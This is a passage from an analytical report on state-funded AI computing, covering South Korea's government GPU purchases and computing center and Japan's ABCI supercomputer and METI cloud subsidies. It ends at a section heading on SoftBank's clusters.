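| NHN Cloud | B200 | 7,656 | 6,120 | 1,536 |
| Naver Cloud | H200 | 3,056 | 2,296 | 760 |
| Kakao | B200 | 2,424 | 2,040 | 384 |
| Total | | 13,136 | 10,456 | 2,680 |

Together these GPUs equal about 26,000 H100s. Officials often cite either 13,000 or 10,000 GPUs; the smaller figure leaves out the share that companies receive for hosting them. A Naver official explained the arrangement for a later purchase in Seoul Shinmun's *네이버클라우드, 정부 GPU 사업 사용권 1576장 확보* (2026): the government buys the GPUs, and Naver installs them in its data centers and runs them until 2031 in return for using some for its own business.

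The arrangement also produces larger clusters than India's pool. NHN has wired 4,080 B200s in 510 servers into one cluster and 2,040 B200s in 255 servers into a second. The larger cluster has the computing power of about 9,300 H100s, more than twice that of Sarvam's 4,096 H100s in India.

The chips came later than the government had hoped. In May 2025 it expected to offer the first ones to users as early as October, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Begin Advanced GPU Services as Early as October*. The first shipment reached Korea around the start of December, and the first users got access in February 2026. NHN, which received more than ₩1 trillion of the ₩1.46 trillion, supplied some GPUs from April and opened its data center in western Seoul, with 7,656 liquid-cooled GPUs, on May 13, according to 서's *NHN클라우드, 영등포에 '블랙웰' 7656장 구축…국가 AI 인프라 가동*. The largest part of the purchase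 was about seven months late, a short delay for a data center of this size.

There is good evidence that NHN's chips work. A reporter who visited in August 2026 saw thousands of B200s running, according to 한 (2026), in *[르포] 엔비디아 칩 7656장 열기, 물로 식힌다…NHN클라우드 'AI 심장' 가보니*. TOP500 (2026), a list of the world's fastest supercomputers, ranked an NHN system with B200s 40th in June. The entry's core count matches 255 servers, so NHN probably tested its smaller cluster. The ranking is based on 64-bit calculations and is a poor measure of AI performance, but a system can only score well if its chips work together on one job.

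### Who can use the state's GPUs

The ministry invited the first applications on December 22, 2025, and closed the call on January 28. It offered the 2,296 H200s at Naver and the 2,040 B200s at Kakao, a total of 4,336 GPUs. Users began to receive them in February, according to The Korea Herald.

Universities and public research institutes pay nothing for computing time. Small and medium-sized companies, startups and private research organizations pay 5 to 10% of the market price, and companies led by young entrepreneurs pay half that.

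The ministry reserved NHN's 6,120 GPUs for national projects, including a contest to build Korean AI models, and for further academic and research programs. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *「첨단 GPU 활용 지원 사업」사용자 모집(26-1차) 공고문* (2026) offered companies at least 2,000 B200s in March. Another call has let companies, universities and research institutes apply at any time since April. Large companies cannot apply to either call.

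About 3,000 of the state's 10,000 GPUs went to other ministries' programs, according to Wowtale's *Korea's National AI Project Puts 264 GPUs Within Reach of SMEs* (2026). The ministry for small businesses received 264 B200s, which it passes on free of charge. It set aside 64 for AI in factories and 200 for startups, according to *GPU provision measures under the National AI Project* (2026). Some small companies outside this program have similar needs but pay up to 10% of the market price.

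Even the full charge is low compared with India's, where a startup that rents an H100 through the government's portal pays about 19% of the market price, if the Indian ministry's figures are right. Low charges cost the Korean government more, however, because unlike India in its first three tenders, it pays the full price of the chips in advance and bears the loss in value as they age. A very low price also gives users little reason to return GPUs they don't need. Korea plans to move idle GPUs to other users, which will only work if someone checks how much each project is using.

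Companies that don't qualify, or whose projects the ministry rejects, still have to pay commercial rates. In June 2026, AI companies said that the cost of using GPUs and access to them mattered more than how many the government bought, according to Metro Seoul's *GPU 1만장 시대 열리지만…AI 기업들 "비용 부담은 여전"* (2026).

### The second purchase

The government put ₩2.08 trillion into a second purchase in 2026. The tender required bidders to install the GPUs at one data center and to start service within the year, which favored companies with large buildings and enough electricity, according to ZDNet Korea's *[종합] 네이버·삼성 등 5개사, 2조원 정부 GPU 확충 도전장…AWS·MSP 불참 가닥*. NHN did not bid, choosing to concentrate on its existing project. Five companies applied, and in June the ministry chose Naver Cloud, Samsung SDS (Samsung's IT services company) and the cloud company Elice Group.

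Naver will install 1,008 Rubins and 3,112 B300s, Samsung SDS 1,008 Rubins and 2,016 B300s, and Elice 2,560 B300s, for a total of 9,704 GPUs. The original plan was for 15,000 B200s. The ministry says the newer chips are equal to about 19,000 B200s, roughly 30% more computing power than planned, according to OhmyNews' *'2조' 규모 AI GPU 사업자로 네이버클라우드·삼성SDS·엘리스그룹 선정*.

The ministry's 30% increase holds only for some kinds of calculation. At 8 bits, the B300 is no faster than the B200 and a Rubin equals almost four B200s, so the purchase is worth about 15,500 B200s, only 3% more than the original plan. The ministry seems to have compared the chips at 4 bits, where the B300 is one and a half times as fast as the B200. *정부, 초당 '3경 5000조번 연산' 베라루빈 등 최신 GPU 1만장 공급* (최, 2026) gives the Rubin's speed in its headline as 35,000 trillion operations per second, which is also a 4-bit speed. At 4-bit speeds,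 the purchase is worth about 19,400 B200s. Four-bit numbers are useful mainly for running finished models, so the 30% figure is too high for most training.

The second purchase also shows how expensive these systems have become. The ministry blamed higher prices for memory and storage.

| | 2025 purchase | 2026 purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | ₩1.46 trillion | ₩2.08 trillion |
| GPUs | 13,136 | 9,704 |
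| H100-equivalents | 26,000 | 35,300 |
| Cost per GPU | ₩111 million | ₩214 million |
| Cost per H100-equivalent | ₩56 million | ₩59 million |
| Companies' share of the GPUs | 20% | 34% |
| Companies' share of the computing power | 20% | 21% |

Each GPU in the second purchase costs nearly twice as much, including servers and other equipment, as in the first. It is also about twice as fast on average, so the price of computing power has hardly changed. A new generation of chips normally makes computing power cheaper, and the government may have hoped for that when it planned its budget.

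The companies' larger share of the GPUs is not a better deal for them, because all 3,328 GPUs they may use themselves are B300s, while the state's users get every Rubin GPU and 4,360 B300s. Naver valued the right to use its 1,576 GPUs at about ₩246 billion.

### The position in November 2026

Bae gave the most recent figures on November 13, 2026. The government is buying about 35,000 GPUs directly and has "secured" about 21,000 of them. The other 14,000 should arrive by early 2027, and the government is obtaining another 15,000 through the National AI Computing Center (안, 2026, *배경훈 부총리 "젠슨 황 사임에도 GPU 공급·협력 계속"*). Bae converted the 35,000 figure into B200-equivalents, so it is not a count of individual chips.

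"Secured" probably means delivered here, although in June the ministry also used the word for chips it had not yet ordered. The two purchases total at least 30,000 B200-equivalents by the ministry's method, so 21,000 is too low to cover everything under contract. Bae also contrasted the 21,000 with chips that had not yet arrived.

If so, Korea had received all of the first purchase and between 5,000 and 7,000 of the 7,688 B300s. The two purchases add up to a few thousand fewer than 35,000, and the difference may be a further purchase or part of the sixth national supercomputer. The government expects the supercomputer to start running in late 2026, and the Ministry of Science and ICT's *K-문샷 추진전략* (2026) lists it among the sources of more than 8,000 GPUs for scientific research.

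| Part of the government's 50,000 | GPUs | H100-equivalents | Stage in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 purchase | 13,136 | 26,000 | in service |
| 2026 purchase, B300 | 7,688 | 17,500 | mostly delivered, service due by the end of 2026 |
| 2026 purchase, Rubin | 2,016 | 17,800 | pledged, service due from the first half of 2027 |
| National AI Computing Center | 15,000 | depends on the chips | pledged for 2028 |

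Vice minister Ryu Je-myung told a parliamentary committee in November that the state's 10,000 GPUs from the 2025 budget had arrived and were in use, which supports the entry for that year's purchase. *South Korea Confirms 10,000 Nvidia GPUs Delivered Despite Controversy*, from the news aggregator Head Topics, reports his statement. The article contains errors on other points, but the statement agrees with the reports from NHN's site.

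The change of unit makes the government's target easier to meet. In October 2025 Nvidia spoke of 50,000 GPUs. The government now counts a purchase of 9,704 chips as 19,000, and could reach 50,000 with perhaps 30,000 to 40,000 physical GPUs. This is a reasonable way to count, but the 21,000 can't be meaningfully added to counts of physical chips elsewhere.

Bae wants to buy more GPUs than the agreement covers, and in July 2026 he said he was trying to persuade the rest of the government, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *배경훈 부총리 "AI 추가 투자 위해 정부 내부서 설득 중"*. Each company in the state's model contest had 735 GPUs at the time. Bae thought they could build a model on the level of Mythos, one of the most advanced American models, with 10,000 each. Giving two companies that many would require almost all of the B200-equivalents the government had secured by November.

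### The National AI Computing Center

The remaining 15,000 chips depend on the National AI Computing Center, which has not been built yet. In February 2025 the government expected it to open in 2027, according to Fortune (2025). The government wanted to build and run the center with private companies, but two tenders in May and June 2025 attracted no bids. Under the original terms, private partners would have carried much of the financial risk without having control, because public investors would have held 51% of the operating company and could have made the partners buy them out. The terms also set a quota for Korean-made AI chips.

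The ministry dropped or relaxed these conditions, tried again in September, and received one bid, from a consortium led by Samsung SDS. Bae later recalled that people had worried about low profits from AI data centers when the project began, and said that the mood had since reversed completely, according to 한 (2026), in *[현장] "AI 공급망 핵심 국가로"…정부·민간 협력 '국가AI컴퓨팅센터' 착공*. Companies are more eager to build data centers in Korea than they were, but a single bid, even on improved terms, suggests that this project was still not very attractive in late 2025.

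The consortium includes Naver Cloud, Kakao, the telecom company KT, Samsung Electronics, Samsung's construction company and the regional government. It became the preferred bidder in March 2026 and won the contract in May. In June the partners founded a joint company, KOACC, to build and run the center. Samsung SDS is its largest shareholder, and the science ministry and a state investment fund also hold shares. The project will cost about ₩2.4 trillion through 2030, of which ₩400 billion is equity, according to *'대한민국 AI 심장' 땅끝 해남서 뛴다* (서, 2026).

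Construction began on August 3, 2026, at Solaseado, a development area in Haenam at the southwestern tip of the mainland. The center will have two floors and 40 megawatts of power at first. Its electricity depends on a new substation due in April 2028, and the center should be fully running in the second half of that year. KOACC will install some of the chips at an existing Samsung SDS data center so that users can access them in 2027.

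The target of 15,000 includes Korean AI chips as well as GPUs, and the published plans do not give the number of each. It is also unclear whether Bae's 15,000 are physical chips or B200-equivalents. At the price of the second state purchase, 15,000 GPUs with their servers would cost ₩3.2 trillion, more than the whole project's budget, compared with ₩1.7 trillion at the price of the first. If the target is in B200-equivalents, about 3,900 Rubins would meet it, measured by 8-bit speed.

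The regional government and the local press also mention 50,000 GPUs at the center by 2030, after an expansion to 80 megawatts (한, 2026, *해남 솔라시도, 대한민국 'AI 수도' 첫발…국가AI컴퓨팅센터 전격 착공*). This figure is separate from the government's share of the Nvidia agreement, which is also 50,000 but includes only 15,000 chips at the center. The larger plan looks doubtful because 80 megawatts would power only 40,000 chips if each needs about 2 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment. Rubins need more than 2 kilowatts each, and ₩2.4 trillion would not pay for 50,000 of any recent Nvidia chip for large data centers.

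### What the four companies have installed

The four companies account for 210,000 of the 260,000 GPUs, but none seems to have published a count of those it has installed under the agreement. Nearly all publicly recorded deliveries went to the government. They total roughly 19,000 physical chips, or 7% of the 260,000, a year into a plan that runs for about five. The companies may have received many more without disclosing it.

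Samsung is using Nvidia GPUs, but in unknown numbers. In November 2026 a Samsung researcher described simulations of heat and deformation in chips that take a minute or less with an AI model and one or more GPUs, down from about a day on ordinary processors (박, 2026, *삼성전자 "엔비디아 AI로 반도체 시뮬레이션 4000배 가속"*). Samsung has also used Nvidia software to build a digital twin of one of its plants in Pyeongtaek (Asia Business Daily, 2026, *삼성, 휴머노이드 투입한 '자율형 팹' 선언…"로봇이 장비 점검"*). Neither project requires close to 50,000 GPUs.

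Samsung Electronics' phone and appliance division has started up 517 high-performance servers at a Samsung SDS site in Seoul, according to *삼성전자 DX부문, AX 속도...고성능 컴퓨팅 인프라 구축* (박, 2026). It will probably use them to simulate products and check production processes. Many servers of this kind have no GPUs, so counting them toward the agreement would be a mistake. In September 2026, *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) still described Samsung's 50,000-GPU factory as a plan.

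Samsung SDS broke ground on November 2, 2026, on an AI data center in Gumi that is to support AI in manufacturing and robotics, according to 최 (2026), in *삼성, 영남권 60조원 투자 첫발…구미 60㎿ AI 데이터센터 착공*. The center could hold part of Samsung's share of the GPUs. Its initial 60 megawatts would be enough for about 30,000 current GPUs at 2 kilowatts each.

Kan and colleagues report that SK has since committed to building 2 gigawatts of data centers with Rubin chips, as part of a national plan for 8.4 gigawatts. Even at 4 kilowatts per chip, that would power 500,000 GPUs, ten times SK's share of the 2025 agreement. But the public announcement does not guarantee any number of chips or preferential supply. SK Telecom already owned some AI chips before the agreement, since the government rented about 3,000 H100-equivalents from it and Naver for the first round of the model contest. The number of GPUs SK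 has added since then is not public.

Hyundai's plan is the most specific and the slowest. In February 2026 it announced a ₩5.8 trillion data center with the computing power of 50,000 GPUs in Saemangeum, an area of reclaimed land on the west coast. 정 and 권 report in *현대차그룹, 車 넘어 로봇·AI 정조준…'피지컬 AI 기업' 전환 시동* that Hyundai had signed a contract with Nvidia for 50,000 Blackwells. 설 (2026) reports in *현대차, AI 직접 만든다⋯새만금 500MW 데이터센터에 엔비디아 GPU 확보* that in August an executive said only that the group was securing as many GPUs as it needed. Hyundai will use the center to train and test driving software and to train robots in simulation.

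Construction is to begin in March 2027 and full operations in early 2030, according to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor advances $6.3 bil. AI hub in Saemangeum* (2026). Hyundai planned to set up a company in November 2026 that will buy the GPUs. That company would have little reason to fill the center with Blackwells, because that generation would be about five years old when the center opened. About 13,000 Rubins would provide the same 8-bit computing power as 50,000 B200s, so Hyundai may well meet its goal in computing power without owning 50,000 GPUs. It might also install some GPUs elsewhere before 2030, but it has not announced any plans to do so.

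Naver has the best-documented hardware because it runs part of the state's. It houses the 3,056 H200s from the first purchase and will house 4,120 GPUs from the second. It may use 760 of the first group and 1,576 of the second for itself, a total of 2,336. Nvidia lists Naver's 60,000 GPUs separately from the government's, so the state's GPUs should not count toward the 60,000, though Naver could be tempted to include the ones it uses. Naver has also committed to 200 megawatts of Rubin chips, according to Kan and colleagues. That could power roughly 50,000 to 100,000 GPUs, so this may be the earlier 60,000-GPU pledge with newer chips rather than an addition to it.

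### Two starting points: 2,000 and 65,000

Raymond Teh, Nvidia's head of Asia-Pacific business, said in October 2025 that the agreement would raise Korea's stock of AI GPUs from 65,000 to more than 300,000. But public and private owners in Korea together had only about 2,000 at the end of 2023, according to *Large GPU shipment expected to boost Korea's AI* (박, 2025).

If both figures covered the same chips, Korea would have added 63,000 GPUs in less than two years. At the same article's price of ₩100 million per GPU, they would have cost more than ₩6 trillion, about four times the government's entire 2025 purchase. Purchases that large would have been hard to overlook when Koreans were complaining about a severe shortage.

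The two figures probably count different things. The lower one most likely covers only the H100, which had been on sale for about a year at the end of 2023. The higher one may include older data center chips, smaller chips for graphics and inference, and GPUs that foreign cloud companies operate in Korea. Nvidia did not explain its count, but it knows its own sales best, so 65,000 is plausible as a total for all types. The average chip in that total may be much weaker than an H100.

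The starting figure also affects claims about growth. Going from 65,000 to 325,000 GPUs is a fivefold increase. Starting from 2,000 makes it more than 160-fold, but only because that figure leaves out most of the older chips.

### Would 300,000 GPUs put Korea third?

The claim that Korea would rank third in the world comes from Ha Jung-woo, then the president's secretary for AI. Ha said that Huang had told a closed meeting that the United States had about 20 million GPUs, followed by China, and concluded that 300,000 put Korea third. In the same statement, reported in Jo's article on Korea's AI ambitions, Ha said more cautiously that Korea was "now competing for third place."

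Ha's ranking compares Korea's stock in 2030 with other countries' stocks in 2025. Korea had 65,000 GPUs when Ha spoke. Other countries will also add chips before 2030. Epoch AI estimates that the world's 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold in a single year. According to Lee, Nvidia had also pledged 120,000 Blackwells to the United Kingdom and 100,000 to Germany. Those pledges are smaller than Korea's, but they add to existing chips that Ha did not mention in the ranking.

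A GPU count also doesn't reflect the difference in computing power between an RTX PRO 6000 and a Rubin. The whole Korean agreement covers nearly ten times as many chips as the Rubin installation that Noetra plans in Japan, but with the chips Nvidia named in 2025, it would provide only about twice as much 8-bit computing power.

Korea could still be third by 2030, especially if SK builds close to 2 gigawatts. It would get there mostly through projects the companies announced in 2026, and 300,000 GPUs would no longer be a useful measure of its capacity. Even on Ha's numbers, Korea would be third with 325,000 GPUs, less than 2% of the 20 million in the United States, the leader.

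## Japan: state supercomputers and subsidized cloud companies

Japan spends public money on AI chips in two older ways. The state buys GPUs, as South Korea's does, but a public research institute runs them in its own data center. The state also subsidizes private owners of GPUs, as India's does, but it pays part of the purchase price instead of part of the rent. A newer and larger project, led by the company Noetra, began in 2026.

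At the end of March 2025, the subsidized cloud companies had about 1.6 times the computing power of the state's main AI supercomputer, and they have added much more since.

### ABCI, the state's AI machine

The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research institute, opened the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI) in August 2018 in Kashiwa, near Tokyo. AIST designed it for AI from the start and made it available to outside users. *ABCI 3.0* (Takano, Takizawa and colleagues, 2024), a technical paper by the machine's operators, describes its history.

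| System | Opened | GPUs | Peak 16-bit speed (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAIC (prototype) | 2017 | 400 P100 | 8.6 |
| ABCI 1.0 | 2018 | 4,352 V100 | 550 |
| ABCI 2.0 (extension) | 2021 | 960 A100 | 300 |
| ABCI 3.0 | 2024 | 6,128 H200 | 6,220 |

The P100, V100 and A100 are Nvidia data center chips that predate the Hopper generation. ABCI 3.0 has 6,128 H200s, in 766 servers with eight GPUs each. The GPUs' combined 16-bit speed is about 6,060 petaflops, and the machine's other 160 or so petaflops probably come from the servers' CPUs. The machine counts as 6,128 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of South Korea's first state purchase.

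ABCI 3.0's servers are networked to work together on a single job. Each server has eight network adapters of 200 gigabits per second, one for each GPU. That is half the speed per GPU that SemiAnalysis lists for the H100, so very large training jobs may lose some time to communication. But the network has full bisection bandwidth, which means that any half of the servers can send data to the other half at full speed, so a job can spread over many servers without hitting a bottleneck in the middle.

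AIST began opening the machine in stages in November 2024 and scheduled full operation for January 2025. Users from companies, universities and government can request a whole server or a single GPU with eight processor cores, and software assigns free capacity to waiting jobs. Developers used earlier versions of ABCI to build Japanese language models, including PLaMo, from the company Preferred Networks, and Swallow, from AIST and the Institute of Science Tokyo.

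By 2024 the old machine could no longer meet demand. The operators also thought its role had to change, because Japanese cloud companies were growing with government money. Takano and colleagues want ABCI 3.0 to concentrate on difficult research of national importance, such as sovereign AI, and on helping startups. AIST planned to relax its limits on how many servers a job can use and how long a user can reserve them. Dividing the work with cloud companies this way is sensible, since a company that needs only a few GPUs for a product can rent them commercially.

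Electricity limits what AIST can install next. The site has 6 megawatts, or about 980 watts per GPU, and an H200 alone can draw 700. With the same allowance for other equipment, 6 megawatts would power about 4,300 B200s, with the computing power of about 9,800 H100s. Replacing all the GPUs with B200s would raise the machine's computing power by only 60%. A larger increase would need chips newer than the B200, or another upgrade of the power supply and cooling like the one AIST carried out for ABCI 3.0.

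### A successor to Fugaku, for science

RIKEN, another national research institute, is known for Fugaku, a supercomputer for scientific simulation. It is working with Nvidia and the computer maker Fujitsu on a successor, FugakuNEXT, due around 2030. TechSpot puts the new system's cost at $740 million and describes it as a "zetta-scale" machine for scientific computing.

"Zetta-scale" would mean about a thousand exaflops, which can't refer to the usual 64-bit calculations. Even at 8 bits, a thousand exaflops would take about 57,000 Rubin chips. At the roughly $55,000 per chip TechSpot cites, they would cost more than $3 billion. Chips will be faster by 2030, but the label is probably based on very low-precision numbers or a favorable way of counting. FugakuNEXT is at the pledged stage and adds nothing to Japan's AI capacity in 2026.

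AI supercomputers and scientific supercomputers differ partly in what they are used for. ABCI 3.0 has a peak 64-bit speed of 415 petaflops, about six times the combined 68 petaflops of the 40 machines in India's supercomputing program. It would work well for scientific computing if AIST chose to use it that way.

### Cloud computing as a critical good

Japan's second route is to subsidize cloud companies under the Economic Security Promotion Act of 2022. The law lets the government designate "specified critical products," goods that the country can't do without and might lose access to, and subsidize companies that make their supply more secure. The list includes semiconductors, batteries and "cloud programs," the software that runs cloud services.

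The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) gave its reasons for the subsidies in its policy on cloud programs, published in January 2023 and revised in February 2024. Companies with a business base in Japan had only about 30% of the domestic market for basic cloud services, and their share was falling. Three American companies and one Chinese company had about 70% of the world market. Large providers have lower costs per user, so METI expected the gap to widen until the Japanese providers gave up. Japan would then depend on foreign companies even for systems that handle sensitive government data.

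The law covers cloud programs, which are software, but METI also supports the "production base" for that software, meaning the advanced computers developers use to write and test it. METI counts AI foundation models as a kind of cloud program, so GPU clusters for training them qualify for support.

Japan also has an economic motive. Yuta Akimoto, a METI official, says in a presentation on Japan's generative AI policy (2025) that the country's deficit in digital trade reached ¥6.7 trillion in 2024, and that Japanese companies could reduce it by supplying computing power themselves. This is only partly true of GPU clouds, because a Japanese provider keeps the rental income in the country but still spends much of its investment on imported chips.

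The subsidies make Japan less dependent on foreign cloud operators, who could withdraw a service or come under foreign legal pressure, but they don't reduce its dependence on foreign chips. The largest recipient, the Osaka hosting company SAKURA internet, warns in its annual report (2026) that some equipment comes from overseas and can take a long time to arrive.

### What METI pays and what it asks for

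A company submits a plan to METI. If METI approves it, the company applies for the subsidy from NEDO, a state agency that funds industrial technology. Orders placed before approval do not qualify, according to METI's *Q&A（クラウドプログラム）* (2024).

For the 2024 round, METI offered to cover up to half of eligible costs for universities, public institutes and companies with no more than 2,000 employees, and up to a third for larger companies, according to its notes for applicants. Eligible costs include construction, GPU servers, maintenance, staff and electricity. METI capped eligible costs at ¥7.7 billion per exaflop (1,000 petaflops) of dense 16-bit computing power. The table converts the cap into amounts per GPU.

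| | H100 or H200 | B200 or B300 |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs per exaflop | 1,011 | 444 |
| Maximum eligible cost per GPU | ¥7.6 million | ¥17.3 million |
| Maximum subsidy, smaller company | ¥3.8 million | ¥8.7 million |
| Maximum subsidy, large company | ¥2.5 million | ¥5.8 million |

Programs that count GPUs can encourage companies to fill their plans with cheap, slow chips. Paying by computing power avoids this because slower chips earn a proportionally smaller subsidy.

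The rule was less favorable to chips that manufacturers had not yet announced. METI credited them with 150% of a current chip's speed if they were announced by the end of 2024, 200% if in 2025, and 250% if in 2026. Nvidia's new chips were faster than METI had assumed, with the B200 reaching 2.3 times the H100's 16-bit speed and Rubin 4.0 times. If METI accepts the actual speed, a company that had planned for a chip at 150% and then bought B200s could reach its promised computing power with a third fewer GPUs.

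METI attached several conditions:

- The company had to offer at least 0.75 exaflops (about 760 H100s) by September 2025. For capacity opening later, the minimum was 7.5 exaflops (about 7,600 H100s or 3,300 B200s) by March 2028.
- It had to plan for at least 100 users.
- It had to manage the service mainly from Japan and charge less than the market price for similar computers.
- It had to keep the machines in operation for at least three years. METI chose a short period because the technology changes quickly.

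Foreign companies could take part as partners. Applicants could keep some of the GPUs for their own use. METI's application form gives the example of a company that rents out half its computing power and uses the other half to train its own language model. METI gave higher marks to plans that offered more computing power, for longer, to developers of Japanese AI models.

Japan's price condition is weaker than the one in India's tender, which required providers to match the lowest bid. Applicants to METI submitted their own prices with reference prices for comparison, and the ministry judged whether the applicants' prices were low enough.

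A recipient needs METI's permission before it delays the start of a service, installs slower equipment or reduces capacity. The recipient can extend the plan by up to six months and report this afterwards, if the other conditions still hold.

### Who received the money

METI approved its first cloud plan, from the University of Tokyo, in April 2023, according to its list of approved plans. Sakura followed in June 2023 with a grant of up to ¥6.8 billion (Global Trade Alert, 2023). The largest awards came in 2024. In April METI approved five plans worth up to ¥72.5 billion (*Approval of Plans for Ensuring a Stable Supply of Cloud Programs*, 2024). The telecom company SoftBank received up to ¥42.1 billion in a separate award that year.

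METI's announcement gives no GPU numbers, but a minimum can be calculated from the cap. Highreso, a small GPU cloud company, could receive at most ¥3.85 billion per exaflop, so its ¥7.7 billion award implies at least 2 exaflops, or about 2,000 H100s. The other figures in the table are calculated the same way, assuming that KDDI, GMO and SoftBank fall under the rate for large companies, except for Rutilea's, which is METI's minimum size.

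| Recipient in 2024 | Maximum subsidy | Minimum plan, exaflops | Minimum plan, H100-equivalents | Known hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAKURA internet | ¥50.1 billion | 13.0 | 13,200 | H100, H200 and B200 in service, including about 1,100 B200s for one customer |
| SoftBank | ¥42.1 billion | 16.4 | 16,600 | more than 4,000 Blackwells installed by July 2025 |
| KDDI | ¥10.2 billion | 4.0 | 4,000 | GPU service open |
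| Highreso | ¥7.7 billion | 2.0 | 2,000 | H200 service open since December 2024 |
| Rutilea and AI Fukushima | ¥2.6 billion | 0.75 | 760 | no figures |
| GMO Internet Group | ¥1.9 billion | 0.75 | 760 | H200 in service; up to 336 B300s pledged |

The estimates for KDDI, Highreso and GMO are almost exactly 4, 2 and 0.75 exaflops. Such round numbers suggest that these companies asked for the maximum and that the estimates are close to their real plans.

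GMO's pledged chips are in the 42 eight-GPU servers listed in Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Acquisition of Fixed Assets* (2026). The servers were to arrive in stages from August 2026. It isn't clear whether METI's money pays for any of them.

METI's totals are the best figures for what the companies have installed. Akimoto reports that companies with approved plans had about 9.8 exaflops at the end of March 2025, equal to roughly 9,900 H100s. METI expected 60 exaflops, or about 61,000 H100s, by March 2028. SoftBank's Blackwells and Sakura's 1,100 B200s would have brought the total to about 21 exaflops by early 2026, unless the March 2025 figure already included some of them. Those 21 exaflops and ABCI 3.0 together would be slightly more computing power than South Korea's first state purchase.

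The companies still have to install nearly two-thirds of the 60 exaflops, which would take about 17,000 B300s or 10,000 Rubins. The minimum plans in the table add up to only 37 exaflops, so METI's forecast depends on companies buying more than the awards seem to require, or on new chips again being faster than METI assumed. The result depends mostly on SoftBank and Sakura, which received four-fifths of the 2024 money.

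### Sakura's interrupted expansion

Sakura was known for renting out web servers before it became the largest subsidy recipient. Its 2024 award of up to ¥50.1 billion is larger than its ¥35.3 billion in sales for the year to March 2026. SAKURA internet's *SAKURA no REPORT 2025* (2026) lists buying GPUs and expanding data centers among the foundations of the company's growth strategy.

As Sakura expanded, its sales rose from ¥21.8 billion in the year to March 2024 to ¥31.4 billion the year after, and operating profit reached ¥4.1 billion. Sakura then lowered its forecast for GPU sales after a large generative AI project ended, according to TipRanks' *SAKURA Internet Revises Earnings Forecast Amid GPU Sales Decline*. Meanwhile, it was installing new equipment. In August 2025 it opened a data center made of prefabricated containers at its site in Ishikari, on the northern island of Hokkaido,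 and began renting out B200s.

Sakura eventually found a customer for about 1,100 of the B200s, a large Japanese company that will use them until March 2028. But the negotiations delayed some of the income until the next year, according to Sakura's forecast revision of February 2026. GPU sales still grew by 20%, to ¥8.1 billion, in the year to March 2026. Depreciation, maintenance, rent and staff costs grew faster, and Sakura made an operating loss of ¥0.4 billion. Subsidy income helped keep its overall result positive.

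As of June 2026, Sakura had not decided the type, amount or timing of its next GPU purchase, according to its annual report. Management wanted to keep the existing GPUs busy before buying more. The company had spent ¥8 billion of a planned ¥17 billion on the container data center, but had not set a completion date because it did not know which servers the center would have to house.

The pause was short. In April 2026 a national institution ordered about ¥3.8 billion of time on Sakura's H100 and H200 clusters, to be delivered by March 2027, according to Japan IR's *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large Order for Generative AI* (2026). On July 28 Sakura raised its operating profit forecast from ¥1.5 billion to ¥2.5 billion because its GPU services were doing well (SAKURA internet, 2026). The board approved a new investment in GPU servers the same day. SAKURA internet's *Notice Regarding Investment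 in Infrastructure for Generative AI Services* (2026) cites rapidly growing demand for both training and inference.

Sakura may therefore still complete its plan, but it is far from finished. Its 1,100 B200s provide about 2.5 of the 13 exaflops that its 2024 award implies. Its H100s and H200s add to this, though some may belong to the earlier award.

The episode also shows that a subsidized provider can depend heavily on a few large contracts. According to Data Center Dynamics' *KDDI, Sakura Internet, and Hi-Res to establish GPU system in Japan*, Sakura, KDDI and Highreso have tried to reduce this risk by agreeing to use each other's GPUs and refer customers to one another, so that a provider with idle chips could serve another's customers.

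### Owning GPUs or subsidizing them

Subsidizing companies' GPUs costs the state less per GPU than buying its own. At the maximum cost eligible for METI's subsidy, a cluster with as many H200s as ABCI 3.0 would cost about ¥47 billion. The state would pay all of that if AIST bought the cluster, but at most ¥23 billion if a smaller company bought it and at most ¥16 billion if a large one did.

The state's share can be lower than the official rate. Sakura's capital investment in the year to March 2026 was ¥36.9 billion before it deducted ¥14.3 billion in subsidies and similar payments. The deduction was 39% of the total, below the 50% maximum, probably because some of the spending did not qualify.

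Rising equipment prices further reduce the share of costs that the subsidy covers. GMO expects to pay about ¥20.5 million per B300, including the server, but only ¥17.3 million of that would have counted toward the subsidy under METI's 2024 cap. A large company buying at GMO's price would get back 28% of the cost instead of a third. GMO's price comes to about $57,000 per H100-equivalent, compared with roughly $40,000 in South Korea's second purchase. Korea bought far more GPUs at once, and part of its order was for Rubins, which look cheap when measured by 8-bit speed.

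Subsidizing cloud companies costs the government less than building supercomputers, but gives it less control over how the GPUs are used. AIST can reserve ABCI for research that has no commercial value, while a cloud company has to cover its costs. For example, one large company will use the 1,100 B200s at Sakura until March 2028. If METI paid the maximum for them, they received between ¥6 billion and ¥10 billion of public money. This does little for a startup that needs a B200 now, though METI may still consider it a success if the customer trains Japanese AI models on the GPUs.

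The state can also pay twice for the same GPUs, first through subsidies and then as a customer. The ¥3.8 billion order from the national institution may be an example. This is not necessarily wasteful, because METI requires prices below the market rate and the institution did not have to build its own cluster. But the full public cost of the second route includes such orders and the share of model developers' computing bills that METI pays under its GENIAC program.

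Companies have renewed their hardware faster than the state. AIST made major additions to ABCI in 2018, 2021 and 2024, about once every three years. ABCI 3.0 opened with the H200 when that chip was new, and Highreso began offering it only weeks later. Since then Sakura has added B200s and GMO has ordered B300s, while ABCI's published design still uses only Hopper chips. The companies' advantage depends on having customers, however. Sakura stopped planning purchases as soon as its sales fell short, whereas AIST can replace a machine whenever the government provides the money, even if commercial demand is weak.

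Small users can use ABCI or a commercial cloud without a large commitment. ABCI rents single GPUs, and one Sakura service rents GPU computing by the hour. Users with larger jobs on ABCI compete with other researchers for time on one machine and have to stay within AIST's limits. At a cloud company, they need enough money for a long reservation, and another customer may already have taken the newest chips.

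## Japan: SoftBank's clusters and the Noetra project

The telecom company SoftBank Corp. received up to ¥42.1 billion of METI's cloud subsidies in 2024, second only to Sakura, and has built the largest known group of AI clusters in Japan. In 2026 it helped found Noetra, a company that plans a data center with more computing power than all of Japan's subsidized clouds combined. SoftBank Corp.'s parent, SoftBank Group, is an investment company with much larger plans in the United States.

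### More than 11,000 GPUs

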